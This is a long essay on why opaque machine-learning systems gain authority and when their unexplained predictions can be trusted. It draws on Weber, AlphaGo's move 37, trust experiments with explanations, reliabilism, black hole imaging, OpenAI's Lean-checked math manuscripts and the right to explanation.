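Campolo and Crawford begin with the sociologist Max Weber, who argued early in the twentieth century that modern people no longer believed in mysterious forces and thought they could, in principle, master everything by calculation. He called this disenchantment. Neural networks fit only half of his description. They extend calculation to new areas of life, but even experts can't fully explain why they work so well. Campolo and Crawford call the resulting way of talking "enchanted determinism". Their argument has roughly five steps:

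1. A system predicts accurately, by a measure that its designers chose.
2. Nobody, including the designers, can fully explain why.
3. People therefore describe it as magical or superhuman.
4. This makes it seem too accurate to doubt and too mysterious to question.
5. Institutions can then use it to classify people who don't know what to dispute, and its makers can answer complaints with "how could we have known?"

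Campolo and Crawford find magical language among experts as well as journalists. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said of deep learning that "it's still a kind of magic", and Pedro Domingos wrote in 2012 that machine learning required a lot of "black art". Campolo and Crawford distinguish this enchantment, which sets in when a system succeeds, from ordinary hype, which covers up a technology's failures.

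Step 4 doesn't always follow from step 3, because magical language can also make people trust a system less. Hubert Dreyfus compared AI with alchemy in 1965 to attack its scientific pretensions, and Ali Rahimi of Google later used the same comparison to complain that researchers didn't know why their models worked.

### Move 37

Campolo and Crawford's main example of a surprising output comes from the board game Go. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. A reporter for Wired called the move beautiful and wrote that machines were "now capable of moments of genius". Lee said he was speechless.

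According to Campolo and Crawford, this language makes optimisation look like genius. It leaves out the huge number of earlier games on which DeepMind trained the program, the expensive computers, and the fixed rules that define winning.

Their own description also leaves things out. They write that AlphaGo carried out a pattern analysis of every possible move, but Go has far too many continuations for that. AlphaGo used networks to pick out promising moves, looked ahead from those, and had improved by playing against itself. A network trained on human games gave move 37 a probability of about one in 10,000, but the search rated it highly, so the program played it. This explains why AlphaGo departed from human habit, but not why the move was good in terms a Go player would use. The fourth game also counts against talk of superhuman genius, because Lee won it after a move that AlphaGo had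 considered just as improbable.

Anyone can check who won a game of Go. Campolo and Crawford are more worried about the same language being applied to classifying people. Wang and Kosinski concluded from their dating-site photographs that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Their accuracy figure doesn't support a claim that broad, but this was easier to overlook because the calculation seemed mysterious.

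### A hidden mathematical order

McQuillan's account depends less on accuracy. He points out that Copernicus's first, simple model of the planets made worse predictions than the old Earth-centred one and needed corrections to match it. Copernicus was attracted to the model's symmetry, which McQuillan connects with Neoplatonism, a philosophical tradition that places a perfect mathematical order behind the world of the senses. Galileo then defended the moving Earth against the experience of standing on firm ground.

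McQuillan thinks data science has inherited this attitude. It replaces people's experience with data and finds relations in the data that nobody could perceive directly. These relations are mathematical and describe people from the outside, as physics describes planets, so they have some of the authority of physics. Yet data scientists claim only to find correlations and never have to defend a theory of how the world works. So people treat the findings as superior to experience, although nobody has argued that they are. McQuillan calls this "insight through opacity". He fears that what people say about their own lives will count for less than what a system infers about them.

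This account explains well how a method can gain authority without making causal claims. The comparison with Copernicus is less convincing, because anyone who learned some geometry could see the symmetry of his circles, but nobody can see any symmetry in h₁, the unnamed quantity in the tumour network. People who find an opaque pattern compelling must be assuming that there is an order behind it.

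In one of McQuillan's examples, Chicago's police used an algorithm to produce a "heat list" of people to watch, and a spokesperson answered the charge of racism by saying, in effect, that an algorithm could not be racist. That defense doesn't depend on the algorithm being opaque, since the police could have said the same about a one-page scorecard that anyone could read.

### Results without causes

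In 44 BC, Cicero wrote a dialogue about divination in which his brother Quintus defends the practice and Marcus, who speaks for Cicero, attacks it. Lazaro (2023), in *Algorithmic Divination*, finds today's dispute about prediction in this dialogue. Quintus says people should examine the results of divination rather than its causes. He argues that because observers have recorded signs and outcomes for centuries, it doesn't matter why a crow on the left is a good omen. Lazaro compares this with the claim in a 2013 book on predictive analytics that "prediction trumps explanation".

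Marcus asks what a cleft in an animal's liver could have to do with finding treasure. He also asks how long the soothsayers had observed livers, and how they agreed on which part was favourable. He accepts predictions by doctors and sailors, because a pulse or a leaping cuttlefish has a natural connection with what follows.

Lazaro argues that diviners and developers both read signs that others can't interpret, and both justify their readings by results. The rules of Roman divination were so complicated that outsiders could hardly challenge them, and when a prediction failed, people blamed the interpreter rather than the gods. An official who followed the omens therefore had an excuse if things went badly. Lazaro thinks data now give decision-makers the same protection.

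He notes that developers have safeguards against spurious correlations, and cites findings that AI systems discriminate about 40% less than human loan officers. He doesn't conclude that algorithms are superstition. The biggest difference from superstition is that developers can count a network's errors on held-out cases. Quintus was reasonable to ask about results, but he was wrong about what an honest count of them would show.

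People often don't make that count. In Sapiens' *The Age of Digital Divination*, the anthropologist Matthew Gwynfryn Thomas describes a simulation by Kevin Hong and Joe Henrich of why people overestimate how well divination works. One reason is that failures go unreported. Suppose a diviner is right for 50 of 100 clients, and all the satisfied clients talk about it but only 10 of the others do. Anyone who hears these 50 successes and 10 failures will think the diviner is right 83% of the time. The same underreporting would make someone overestimate predictions made by tossing a coin, which has no hidden workings. With algorithms, some failures can't be observed at all. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

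### A telescope for data

*The Nooscope manifested* (Pasquinelli and Joler, 2020) offers a less mysterious picture of machine learning, describing it as an instrument of "knowledge magnification" that helps people perceive patterns in data too large for them to survey, much as a telescope helps them see distant objects. The idea comes from Leibniz, who hoped that a universal language of numbers would strengthen the mind more than lenses strengthen the eye.

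Pasquinelli and Joler compare machine learning to a lens, which distorts what passes through it. For them, studying machine learning means measuring that distortion, which they trace to three stages. Society contains inequalities before anyone collects data about it. People then choose the data and label them, often with outdated categories. Finally, the algorithm compresses the data and loses detail, which can make the earlier distortions worse.

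Pasquinelli and Joler see opacity as a normal condition of new machines. Engineers built working steam engines before anyone knew the laws of thermodynamics that explain them. Pasquinelli and Joler accept that the black-box problem is real in deep networks, and they call full interpretability a myth, but they object to rhetoric that treats AI as an alien power that nobody can study or control.

Comparing AI to an instrument puts responsibility back on people, because we expect surveyors to check a theodolite before relying on it. But the comparison makes checking AI look too easy. Early astronomers could point a telescope at a distant tower and then walk over to see whether the image was right. When a network infers a trait from a face, there may be no comparable way to check the result, and the pattern it finds may come from the photographs rather than the people in them.

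The instrument view also leaves open whether accuracy alone could produce the authority that the critics describe. People rely on thermometers and pocket calculators without knowing how they work, but don't treat them as oracles. This suggests that a good record is enough to make people rely on a tool, but not enough to inspire awe. The awe may come from surprise, since a calculator gives answers of a kind people already know how to find, whereas AlphaGo's move 37 contradicted what experts believed.

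### Who benefits from the black box

Salvaggio suspects that talk of black boxes has a commercial motive. He argues that people would normally consider a product shoddy if its maker could not control it, but awe leads them to see the lack of control as a sign of power. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that people's failure to understand AI systems is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That is an exaggeration if Pasquinelli and Joler are right about steam engines.

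The opacity is real. Salvaggio himself says that Amodei speaks accurately about the inner workings of networks. Researchers such as Nanda spent long hours working out how one tiny network adds, which would be strange if they already knew how the large ones worked. Companies also publish some of this research, and a firm that wanted its product to stay mysterious would have little reason to fund it.

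Both sides can be right, because a company may not know which pattern led to an output but does know which data it bought, how it tested the system and what hidden instructions it added. Salvaggio gives the example of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk promoted as a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and says its distinctive character came from a line of plain English in its hidden instructions. A company can disclose such a line without interpreting any of the model's neurons.

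Honest ignorance about a network is therefore a poor excuse for what the company did with it. If anything, the company should be more careful, just as a drug maker that doesn't know how a drug works has to rely more on trials. Campolo and Crawford explain how enchantment could shield companies from liability, but they infer this from how people talk and don't describe a company that escaped liability this way.

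### Advice without reasons

Critics say that unexplained calculation has a special authority. If so, people should follow it more readily than other advice. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported an experiment in which 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw another estimate. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards it when they believed it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they believed the same number came from other people. They knew almost nothing about how the algorithm worked, so the result fits the critics' claim.

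This authority can weaken when people see errors, though. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that trust depended on both the accuracy people were told about and the accuracy they observed, and that the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated accuracy. McQuillan thinks commitment to data science survives disappointing results. That may be true of institutions, which often don't see the results, but individuals who see errors do respond to them.

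Campolo and Crawford's account also suggests that explaining an accurate system should make it seem less magical. The evidence is divided. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared text classifiers that differed widely in accuracy, with and without explanations. Adding an explanation to the most accurate classifier lowered people's trust in it, perhaps because they had expected it to reason as a person would. People distrusted the least accurate classifier whatever explanation came with it. By contrast, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that explanations given as rules, pictures or ordinary language all raised scores on a trust questionnaire.

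Strange explanations don't reliably impress people either. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people saw an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to a human or did not. Those who saw the less meaningful explanations significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy.

### Empty explanations

In a 1970s experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked 120 people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the person wanted to copy five pages, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. When the person wanted to copy 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none.

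Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same with a diet app. They asked 30 people, all with a background in IT, to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The other ten read that the app had used the mother's details to calculate her calories and nutrients.

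| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The groups are too small for firm conclusions. If an empty explanation had no effect on the choice of lunch, the four salad-choosers in the first two groups would still all be in the same group by chance about 9% of the time. The differences in trust and in the feeling of understanding are larger. The app was also a mock-up with fixed recommendations, so there was no calculation to understand, and even the full explanation described a fictional one.

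These results count against the idea that mystery creates authority, since the bare recommendation persuaded nobody, while the appearance of a reason helped. The critics could reply that their account requires a record of accuracy, which the app lacked. They could also reply, with good reason, that "the algorithm calculated it" is exactly the kind of appeal to authority they have in mind.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues got a different result. They asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and used "bogus" explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect what the AI had done. People who saw these explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people who saw none. The results may differ because an explanation about a song gives people something to disagree with, whereas "the algorithm takes it into account"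 does not.

### Language models that always have a reason

Language models usually explain their answers, because they can produce a fluent reason for almost anything. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such reasons affect people who can't check the answers themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

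One group saw only the model's answers. The others also saw its written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards, so they were strictly post-hoc explanations. The last column below follows from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
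|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only weakly. Written reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by 2. It improved people's overall accuracy from 54% to 60%, as much as seeing both sides did. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest when people saw no explanation. Each percentage is based on at most 100 judgments, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, including the apparent advantage of seeing both sides when the answer was wrong.

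The participants also rated the written reasoning and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer. They seem to have trusted these explanations less than the critics would expect.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives clearer evidence that presentation can change how much people follow advice without making them better judges of it. The AI in this experiment was right 75% of the time. With a richer interface, people followed correct advice more often (77.4% versus 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%). Since most of the advice was correct, the share of good decisions rose from about 62% to 67%. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, the share would have been about 56% with either interface.

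*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a smaller experiment on how over-reliance happens, in which 77 people used a language model that researchers had supplied with plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much tended not to read the task carefully, to copy whole paragraphs, and to accept false statements even after hesitating over them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people considered a chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". People trusted these answers because they seemed ordinary, which is almost the reverse of enchantment.

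*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses two terms that help to distinguish accepting an AI's unexplained answer from using older instruments. People who give a calculator one step of a problem and keep control of the rest are offloading. Those who adopt an AI's answer as their own with hardly any scrutiny are doing what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". A system only has to be convenient for people to surrender to it in this sense, even if they don't find it mysterious.

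### Illusions of understanding in science

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in Nature in 2024 that scientists are vulnerable too. No scientist can know everything, so all of them rely on others, and people easily mistake knowledge available to them for knowledge they have. AI tools make this mistake more likely because scientists expect them to be faster and more objective than any colleague.

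Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions that scientists may have when they use AI tools. When a tool predicts a phenomenon well, scientists may think they understand it more deeply than they do. They may think they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tool. They may also think the tool has no point of view, although it reflects its data and its makers. Messeri and Crockett warn that if many scientists come to depend on the same tools, researchers could produce more work while understanding less.

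Scientists have always used instruments and results they couldn't explain themselves, but somebody else usually could. A biologist who doesn't know how a microscope works can learn from someone who does. When an opaque network produces a result, there may be nobody who can explain how it did so.

But this difference may also make the first illusion less likely. In 2016, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena, such as rocks that glow. People thought they understood a phenomenon better when they read that scientists could explain it than when they read that scientists could not yet do so, even though they never saw the explanation. A pattern that everyone admits is unexplained should therefore create little false understanding. When a network turned out to recognise sex from images of the retina, eye doctors didn't think they knew why, and several groups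 tried to find out. A heatmap over the optic disc is more likely to create false understanding, because people can mistake it for an explanation.

In 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues published an analysis of about 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but AI-supported research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. This fits Messeri and Crockett's warning, although the narrowing could also occur because AI is easiest to use in fields that already have plenty of data. The analysis can't show whether scientists had an illusion of covering more than they did, because it measured only what they studied.

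## When an unexplained pattern may be relied on, and when reasons are owed

Deciding whether to believe a prediction from an unexplained pattern is simpler than deciding whether someone is owed a reason for it. A scientist can ask whether the prediction should be believed while admitting that nobody understands the pattern. Someone denied a loan because of such a pattern may also want a reason, and may be entitled to one even if the prediction was accurate.

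### Believing a result without following the calculation

Durán and Formanek accept that people can't follow most scientific computations, and deny that this makes the results unbelievable. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of the philosopher Alvin Goldman to computer simulations. The argument goes like this:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs and not false ones.
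2. Running a program and believing its result can be such a process.
3. Evidence from outside the calculation can show that the program is reliable.
4. Nobody has to follow the steps of the calculation to collect that evidence.
5. So people can be justified in believing a result whose calculation they can't follow.

Goldman explains the first premise with the example of coffee. A good espresso today makes a good one tomorrow likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck.

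Durán and Formanek spend most of their argument on the third premise, for which they give four kinds of evidence. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements. Another is robustness analysis, which tests whether models built in different ways produce similar results. Epidemiologists did this for an influenza epidemic in Italy by comparing a simulation of individual people with one that divided the population into cells on a map. The third kind is the program's past successes and failures. The fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

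In Goldman's theory, a person can be justified in a belief without knowing that the process that produced it is reliable. Durán and Formanek require more of scientists, who must be able to say why they trust a verification method. Schelling's simulation of segregation, for example, is of little use if its supposedly random starting positions come from a faulty random number generator. Someone has to justify trusting the generator, and then the test of the generator, and Durán and Formanek concede that they can't say where this chain ends. The same problem arises with a thermometer calibrated against another thermometer, so it is hardly unique to computers.

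The view fits trained networks less well than simulations. Verification compares a program with equations that somebody wrote beforehand, and a network has no such equations. One can verify that the computer multiplies and adds correctly, but nearly all the evidence that the network is reliable has to come from validation.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning anyway. He adds indicators such as the standards of a research field and the scrutiny of a scientific community. He also stresses that reliability is a propensity, meaning that a reliable system would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, whatever its record so far.

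Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they assigned the labels at random and trained the network again, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result was not just memorisation. Durán describes the network as right about 95% of the time, which isn't quite what the figure means, because an AUC measures ranking. But he denies that the network's output would justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal.

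That is surely the right verdict, but it does not obviously follow from reliabilism. By Durán's definition, an algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, and on these photographs the network did. He says the belief would be unjustified however accurate the network was. If so, something other than reliability is missing, such as evidence of a link between faces and crime. A reliabilist could reply more simply that the network would not stay accurate on different photographs. The police supplied many of the pictures of criminals, and critics of the study noticed that the law-abiding men in the published examples wore white collars and seemed to be smiling faintly. If that reply is right, the network is unreliable, but we have reason to think so only because somebody looked at what it might be using.

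### Which cases count

An AI system's reliability is measured on past cases and may not hold for new cases that differ from them. Doboszewski and Elder describe an example from cosmology, in which researchers trained a model on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. The model could infer how much matter a universe contained from the properties of a single galaxy, with an error of up to 10%. But a model trained on galaxies from one family of simulations could not do this for galaxies from another, and nobody could easily tell why because the network was opaque.

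Durán would answer that such a model was never reliable in his sense, because it lacked the right propensity. This is fair as a definition, but it is little help to a scientist who has to decide whether the propensity is there and has only the test results from one family of simulations.

Even without a new setting, it can be unclear which cases to count when judging reliability, which philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose a network diagnoses 950 of 1,000 patients correctly, but only 20 of the 1,000 were under 40, and it was right about 12 of those. A doctor who uses it on a 35-year-old could call it 95% reliable or 60% reliable. Narrowing the class further doesn't settle the matter, because the narrowest class contains only this patient, and the network is either right or wrong about them.

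Widening the class as far as possible is no better. In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated three-dimensional models of vehicles and showed them to a network that recognised such vehicles in their usual positions. It misclassified about 97% of the possible poses, and classified an overturned school bus as a snowplough. If every pose counted equally, the network would be rated unreliable even for a bus standing on its wheels. A natural solution is to measure reliability over cases that resemble the one at hand in the respects that affect how well the system works. For the 35-year-old, this means using the 60% figure, with a warning that 20 patients is a very small sample. This works when people know which respects matter, but with an opaque network they often don't, and they may not think to separate patients by the machine that scanned them.

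Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, thinks that reliability would not be enough even if these problems were solved. If 2% of patients have a disease, a system that declares everyone healthy is right 98% of the time but detects no cases. Vandenburgh compares this with a well-known puzzle about evidence. A bus has caused a crash, and the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. Blaming the company would be right four times out of five, but no court should hold it liable on that basis, because its share of the buses has nothing to do with who caused this crash.

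Vandenburgh concludes that a trustworthy system must not only be right on average but also put its users in a position to know that its outputs are correct. To know this, a user must have a "safe" belief, meaning one that could not easily have been false in similar circumstances. Somebody who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief, but would have formed a false one by looking ten minutes later. A belief based on a COVID-19 detector that responds to the space above a patient's shoulders is unsafe in a similar way, since the patient could easily have stood a little differently.

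This is too demanding as a condition on all belief. People sensibly take an umbrella when the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain, though they don't know it will rain. Vandenburgh's argument is more convincing when acting on a belief means blaming someone or means nobody will look any further. The safety condition is also useful to a reliabilist because it suggests testing whether the answer stays correct when the circumstances change slightly, such as when the patient or the camera is moved.

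### Opaque methods in black hole imaging

Astronomers cannot visit a black hole to check a picture of it, so they have had to work out when to trust an indirect method. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio telescopes around the world to act as one Earth-sized instrument. The telescopes sample only a few points of the incoming signal, so many images fit the same data. The astronomers reconstruct each image by several methods. They trust the ring that appears in most of the reconstructions, but treat the bright spots on it as artefacts because their positions vary with the method.

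Analysing telescope data takes time. The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration's 2025 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used observations from 2021, and planned telescopes will collect far more data. Machine learning could speed up the analysis, and Doboszewski and Elder argue that researchers may use it without understanding how it works if they meet certain conditions. The training data must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers must keep track of biases that their choices introduce. They must also have tested the method in a domain they have already explored by other means. Beyond that domain, its results must agree with those of independent methods.

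The last condition excludes some attractive results. PRIMO, a machine-learning method trained on 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes, produced an image of M87's black hole about twice as sharp as the original. Doboszewski and Elder don't trust the extra detail, because no other method can confirm it. PRIMO also took the black hole's mass partly from the 2019 analysis of the same observations, so the two images are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If two methods are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1%. If their errors have the same cause, both are wrong in 10%, and their agreement adds no evidence.

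The physical simulations that methods like PRIMO learn from are a more serious source of opacity than PRIMO itself, which is not especially opaque. For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, astronomers listed 11 observed facts that a simulation should reproduce. None of their standard models reproduced all 11. Six less conventional models seemed to, but in longer runs each failed to reproduce at least one. Astronomers can't say with confidence which assumptions cause the failures. A network trained on these simulations would learn their errors, and inspecting the network would not reveal them.

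Doboszewski and Elder largely accept an awkward consequence, that an opaque method is most trustworthy where another method could have done the job. It can then save years of work, since astronomers need to check only some of its results. But there is little reason to trust it where it would be the only source of information. Medicine is sometimes better placed, because researchers can compare a prediction about cancer within six years with what happens in that time.

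### Control over what a model represents

Humphreys fears that machine learning pushes scientists out of the centre of science, because the machine constructs its own representations and people may be unable to translate them. Ratti examines this fear by asking what scientists control. He says they have epistemic control over a method to the extent that it meets two conditions. The first, tracking, is that what the method does must be responsive to the standards of their field. The second, tracing, is that some of them must be able to explain, in the terms of their field, how the method reached its result. Biologists have both with the polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA, because they have benchmarks for every step and can explain how the steps lead to the outcome.

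According to Ratti, a network takes this control away for some aims but not others. Cancer biologists often want a mechanism, an account of which molecules do what to which others. A large network can't supply one, because nobody can match its parts with molecules or its connections with what molecules do. But biologists also want to sort tumours into types, and they can check the network's groups against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the network formed them. Ratti concludes that Humphreys overstated the loss of control.

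Ratti also points out how much people decide, including which data to use and what counts as doing well. The developers of a cancer test, for example, have to decide how to trade off precision (the share of people it flags who are ill) against recall (the share of ill people it flags).

This second argument is weaker. A team could choose its data and its measure of success with great care and still have a network that recognises scanners. The team would control much of the project, but not what the network represents, which was Humphreys's worry. Ratti himself counts shortcuts as failures of tracking. The argument about aims is better, but it has a drawback that Ratti also points out. If networks are good at classification and useless for studying mechanisms, a field that adopts them will drift towards questions of classification. The tool would then influence which standards biologists cared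 about, even if they still controlled how well it met them.

### The cost of being wrong

How much evidence is needed to rely on a pattern depends on what happens if the pattern is false. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk. In the invented tumour score example, the patient had a 27% probability of cancer. Suppose that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. The expected harm is 0.27 × 9, or 2.43, without a biopsy and 0.73 × 1, or 0.73, with one, so the doctor should do the biopsy. Any probability above 10% would justify it. But if the doctor were deciding whether to remove part of the lung, and an unnecessary operation were four times as bad as a delayed one, the probability would have to be above 80%, so the same 27% would not justify operating.

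A system also needs more testing when its errors would do more harm. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent test cases, its true error rate is probably below 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a mistake. These figures hold only for cases like those in the test.

Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, concludes that when scientists use a model to understand something, higher risk demands both better evidence that the model fits the world and more transparency about the inferences it makes. A reliabilist will accept the demand for evidence but may resist the demand for transparency, arguing that there is no need to look inside a system if testing has shown it to be reliable enough for the stakes.

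One answer is that testing seldom shows that a system is reliable when the stakes are very high. Nobody has 30,000 cases of a rare disease to test it on, and the dangerous situation may never have come up. Inspecting how the system works can then reveal that it relies on something irrelevant before this does any harm. The demand for transparency can therefore be compatible with reliabilism, as a demand for more evidence of reliability. That evidence is more valuable when errors would do more harm and there are fewer test cases.

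### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a result can come from an opaque source and still be beyond reasonable doubt. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. They form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step.

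The checking program's result does not depend on how anyone found the proof. Its core is small, its rules are public, and other people can run it again or write their own checker. A person who trusts the program can believe the theorem without understanding the proof or knowing anything about the model, and following the model's calculation would give them no further reason to believe it.

A reliabilist would describe the case as a chain of processes in which a very reliable checker makes up for a much less reliable author. The main remaining uncertainty is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A statement that uses subtraction may therefore be provable in Lean but mean something different from what a mathematician intended. Somebody has to read the statement and its definitions,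 though not the whole proof.

About 42% of the main results had this protection, a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites OpenAI's repository. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, which were related. It also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports from Retraction Watch. Infobae credits outside experts with noticing the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

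Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is about 2.4%, but this is a poor estimate of how many are wrong. It counts only what people had found within a short time, and some of the revisions only concerned citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, and some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. For the unchecked manuscripts, people have to rely on how often the model is right, which they can't work out from its successes alone. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

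A correct result can also be of little use to mathematicians. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems but could make no sense of the paper. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage", according to Infobae, although Hector Pasten in Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

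Citation had been contentious since the summer, when OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without proper credit. OpenAI had also released Lean versions of those results, but no proof checker could have caught the problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. Willison (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI said each result had cost less than $2,000, but not how many problems it had spent the money on without success.

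No check like Lean's exists for a correlation. A theorem about all even numbers covers the ones nobody has looked at, but a correlation in 10,000 scans is a fact only about those scans. Whether it holds for the next patient depends on the patient, the hospital and the disease, and no program can derive that from the data. A computer could easily prove that the original drug network outputs 1 for whole doses exactly when a patient takes one drug, but this theorem is about arithmetic and would hold even if both drugs were useless.

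### What a person is owed

Everything so far concerns whether to believe a result. But someone judged by an institution may accept that its system is reliable and still have a complaint. The Blue Bus company could agree that it probably caused the crash, yet object that this kind of probability doesn't justify making it pay.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the fullest argument for such a complaint in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Banks, employers and courts have power over people who can't easily avoid dealing with them. Those people have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to plan around an institution's rules and hold it to account when it makes a mistake or treats them unfairly. To do this, they need to know what the rules are, how the rules led to the decision in their case, and what is supposed to justify the rules. Vredenburgh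 concludes that people have a right to an explanation, because this interest is so important and explaining is usually a burden institutions can bear.

A bank might subtract 15 points for every missed payment and refuse anyone below 40. An applicant with 35 points and one missed payment who sees the scorecard can reply that the payment arrived on time and the bank lost it. If the record is right, the applicant can work out how to reach 40, or argue that 15 points is too harsh for one missed payment. An applicant who learns only that a network produced a low number can do none of this, even if the number is an accurate prediction.

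The most common reply is that accuracy matters more than reasons. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared an algorithm with New York judges who decided which defendants to release before trial. They estimated that the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to 25% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people with no more missed dates. If that is right, insisting on a judge who gives reasons could mean months in jail for people the algorithm would have released. The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar point about medicine, where doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

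Aspirin is a good argument for relying on an unexplained pattern when forming a belief, or when treating a patient who has agreed to the treatment. A defendant hasn't agreed to the algorithm, and has an interest in disputing its result that a patient with a headache lacks. The bail study is harder to answer, but accuracy doesn't always conflict with giving reasons. A system that is right in 95% of 100,000 cases is wrong about 5,000 people, and an explanation is one way for them to find and correct the error.

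A readable score is sometimes at least as accurate as an unreadable one, and then accuracy is no reason to prefer the unreadable one. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed in 2018 that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending with about 67% accuracy. COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses far more information, was about 65% accurate. Cynthia Rudin, whose work Doboszewski and Elder discuss, thinks readable models can often match unreadable ones if developers put in the effort, though physicists dispute this for their own field.

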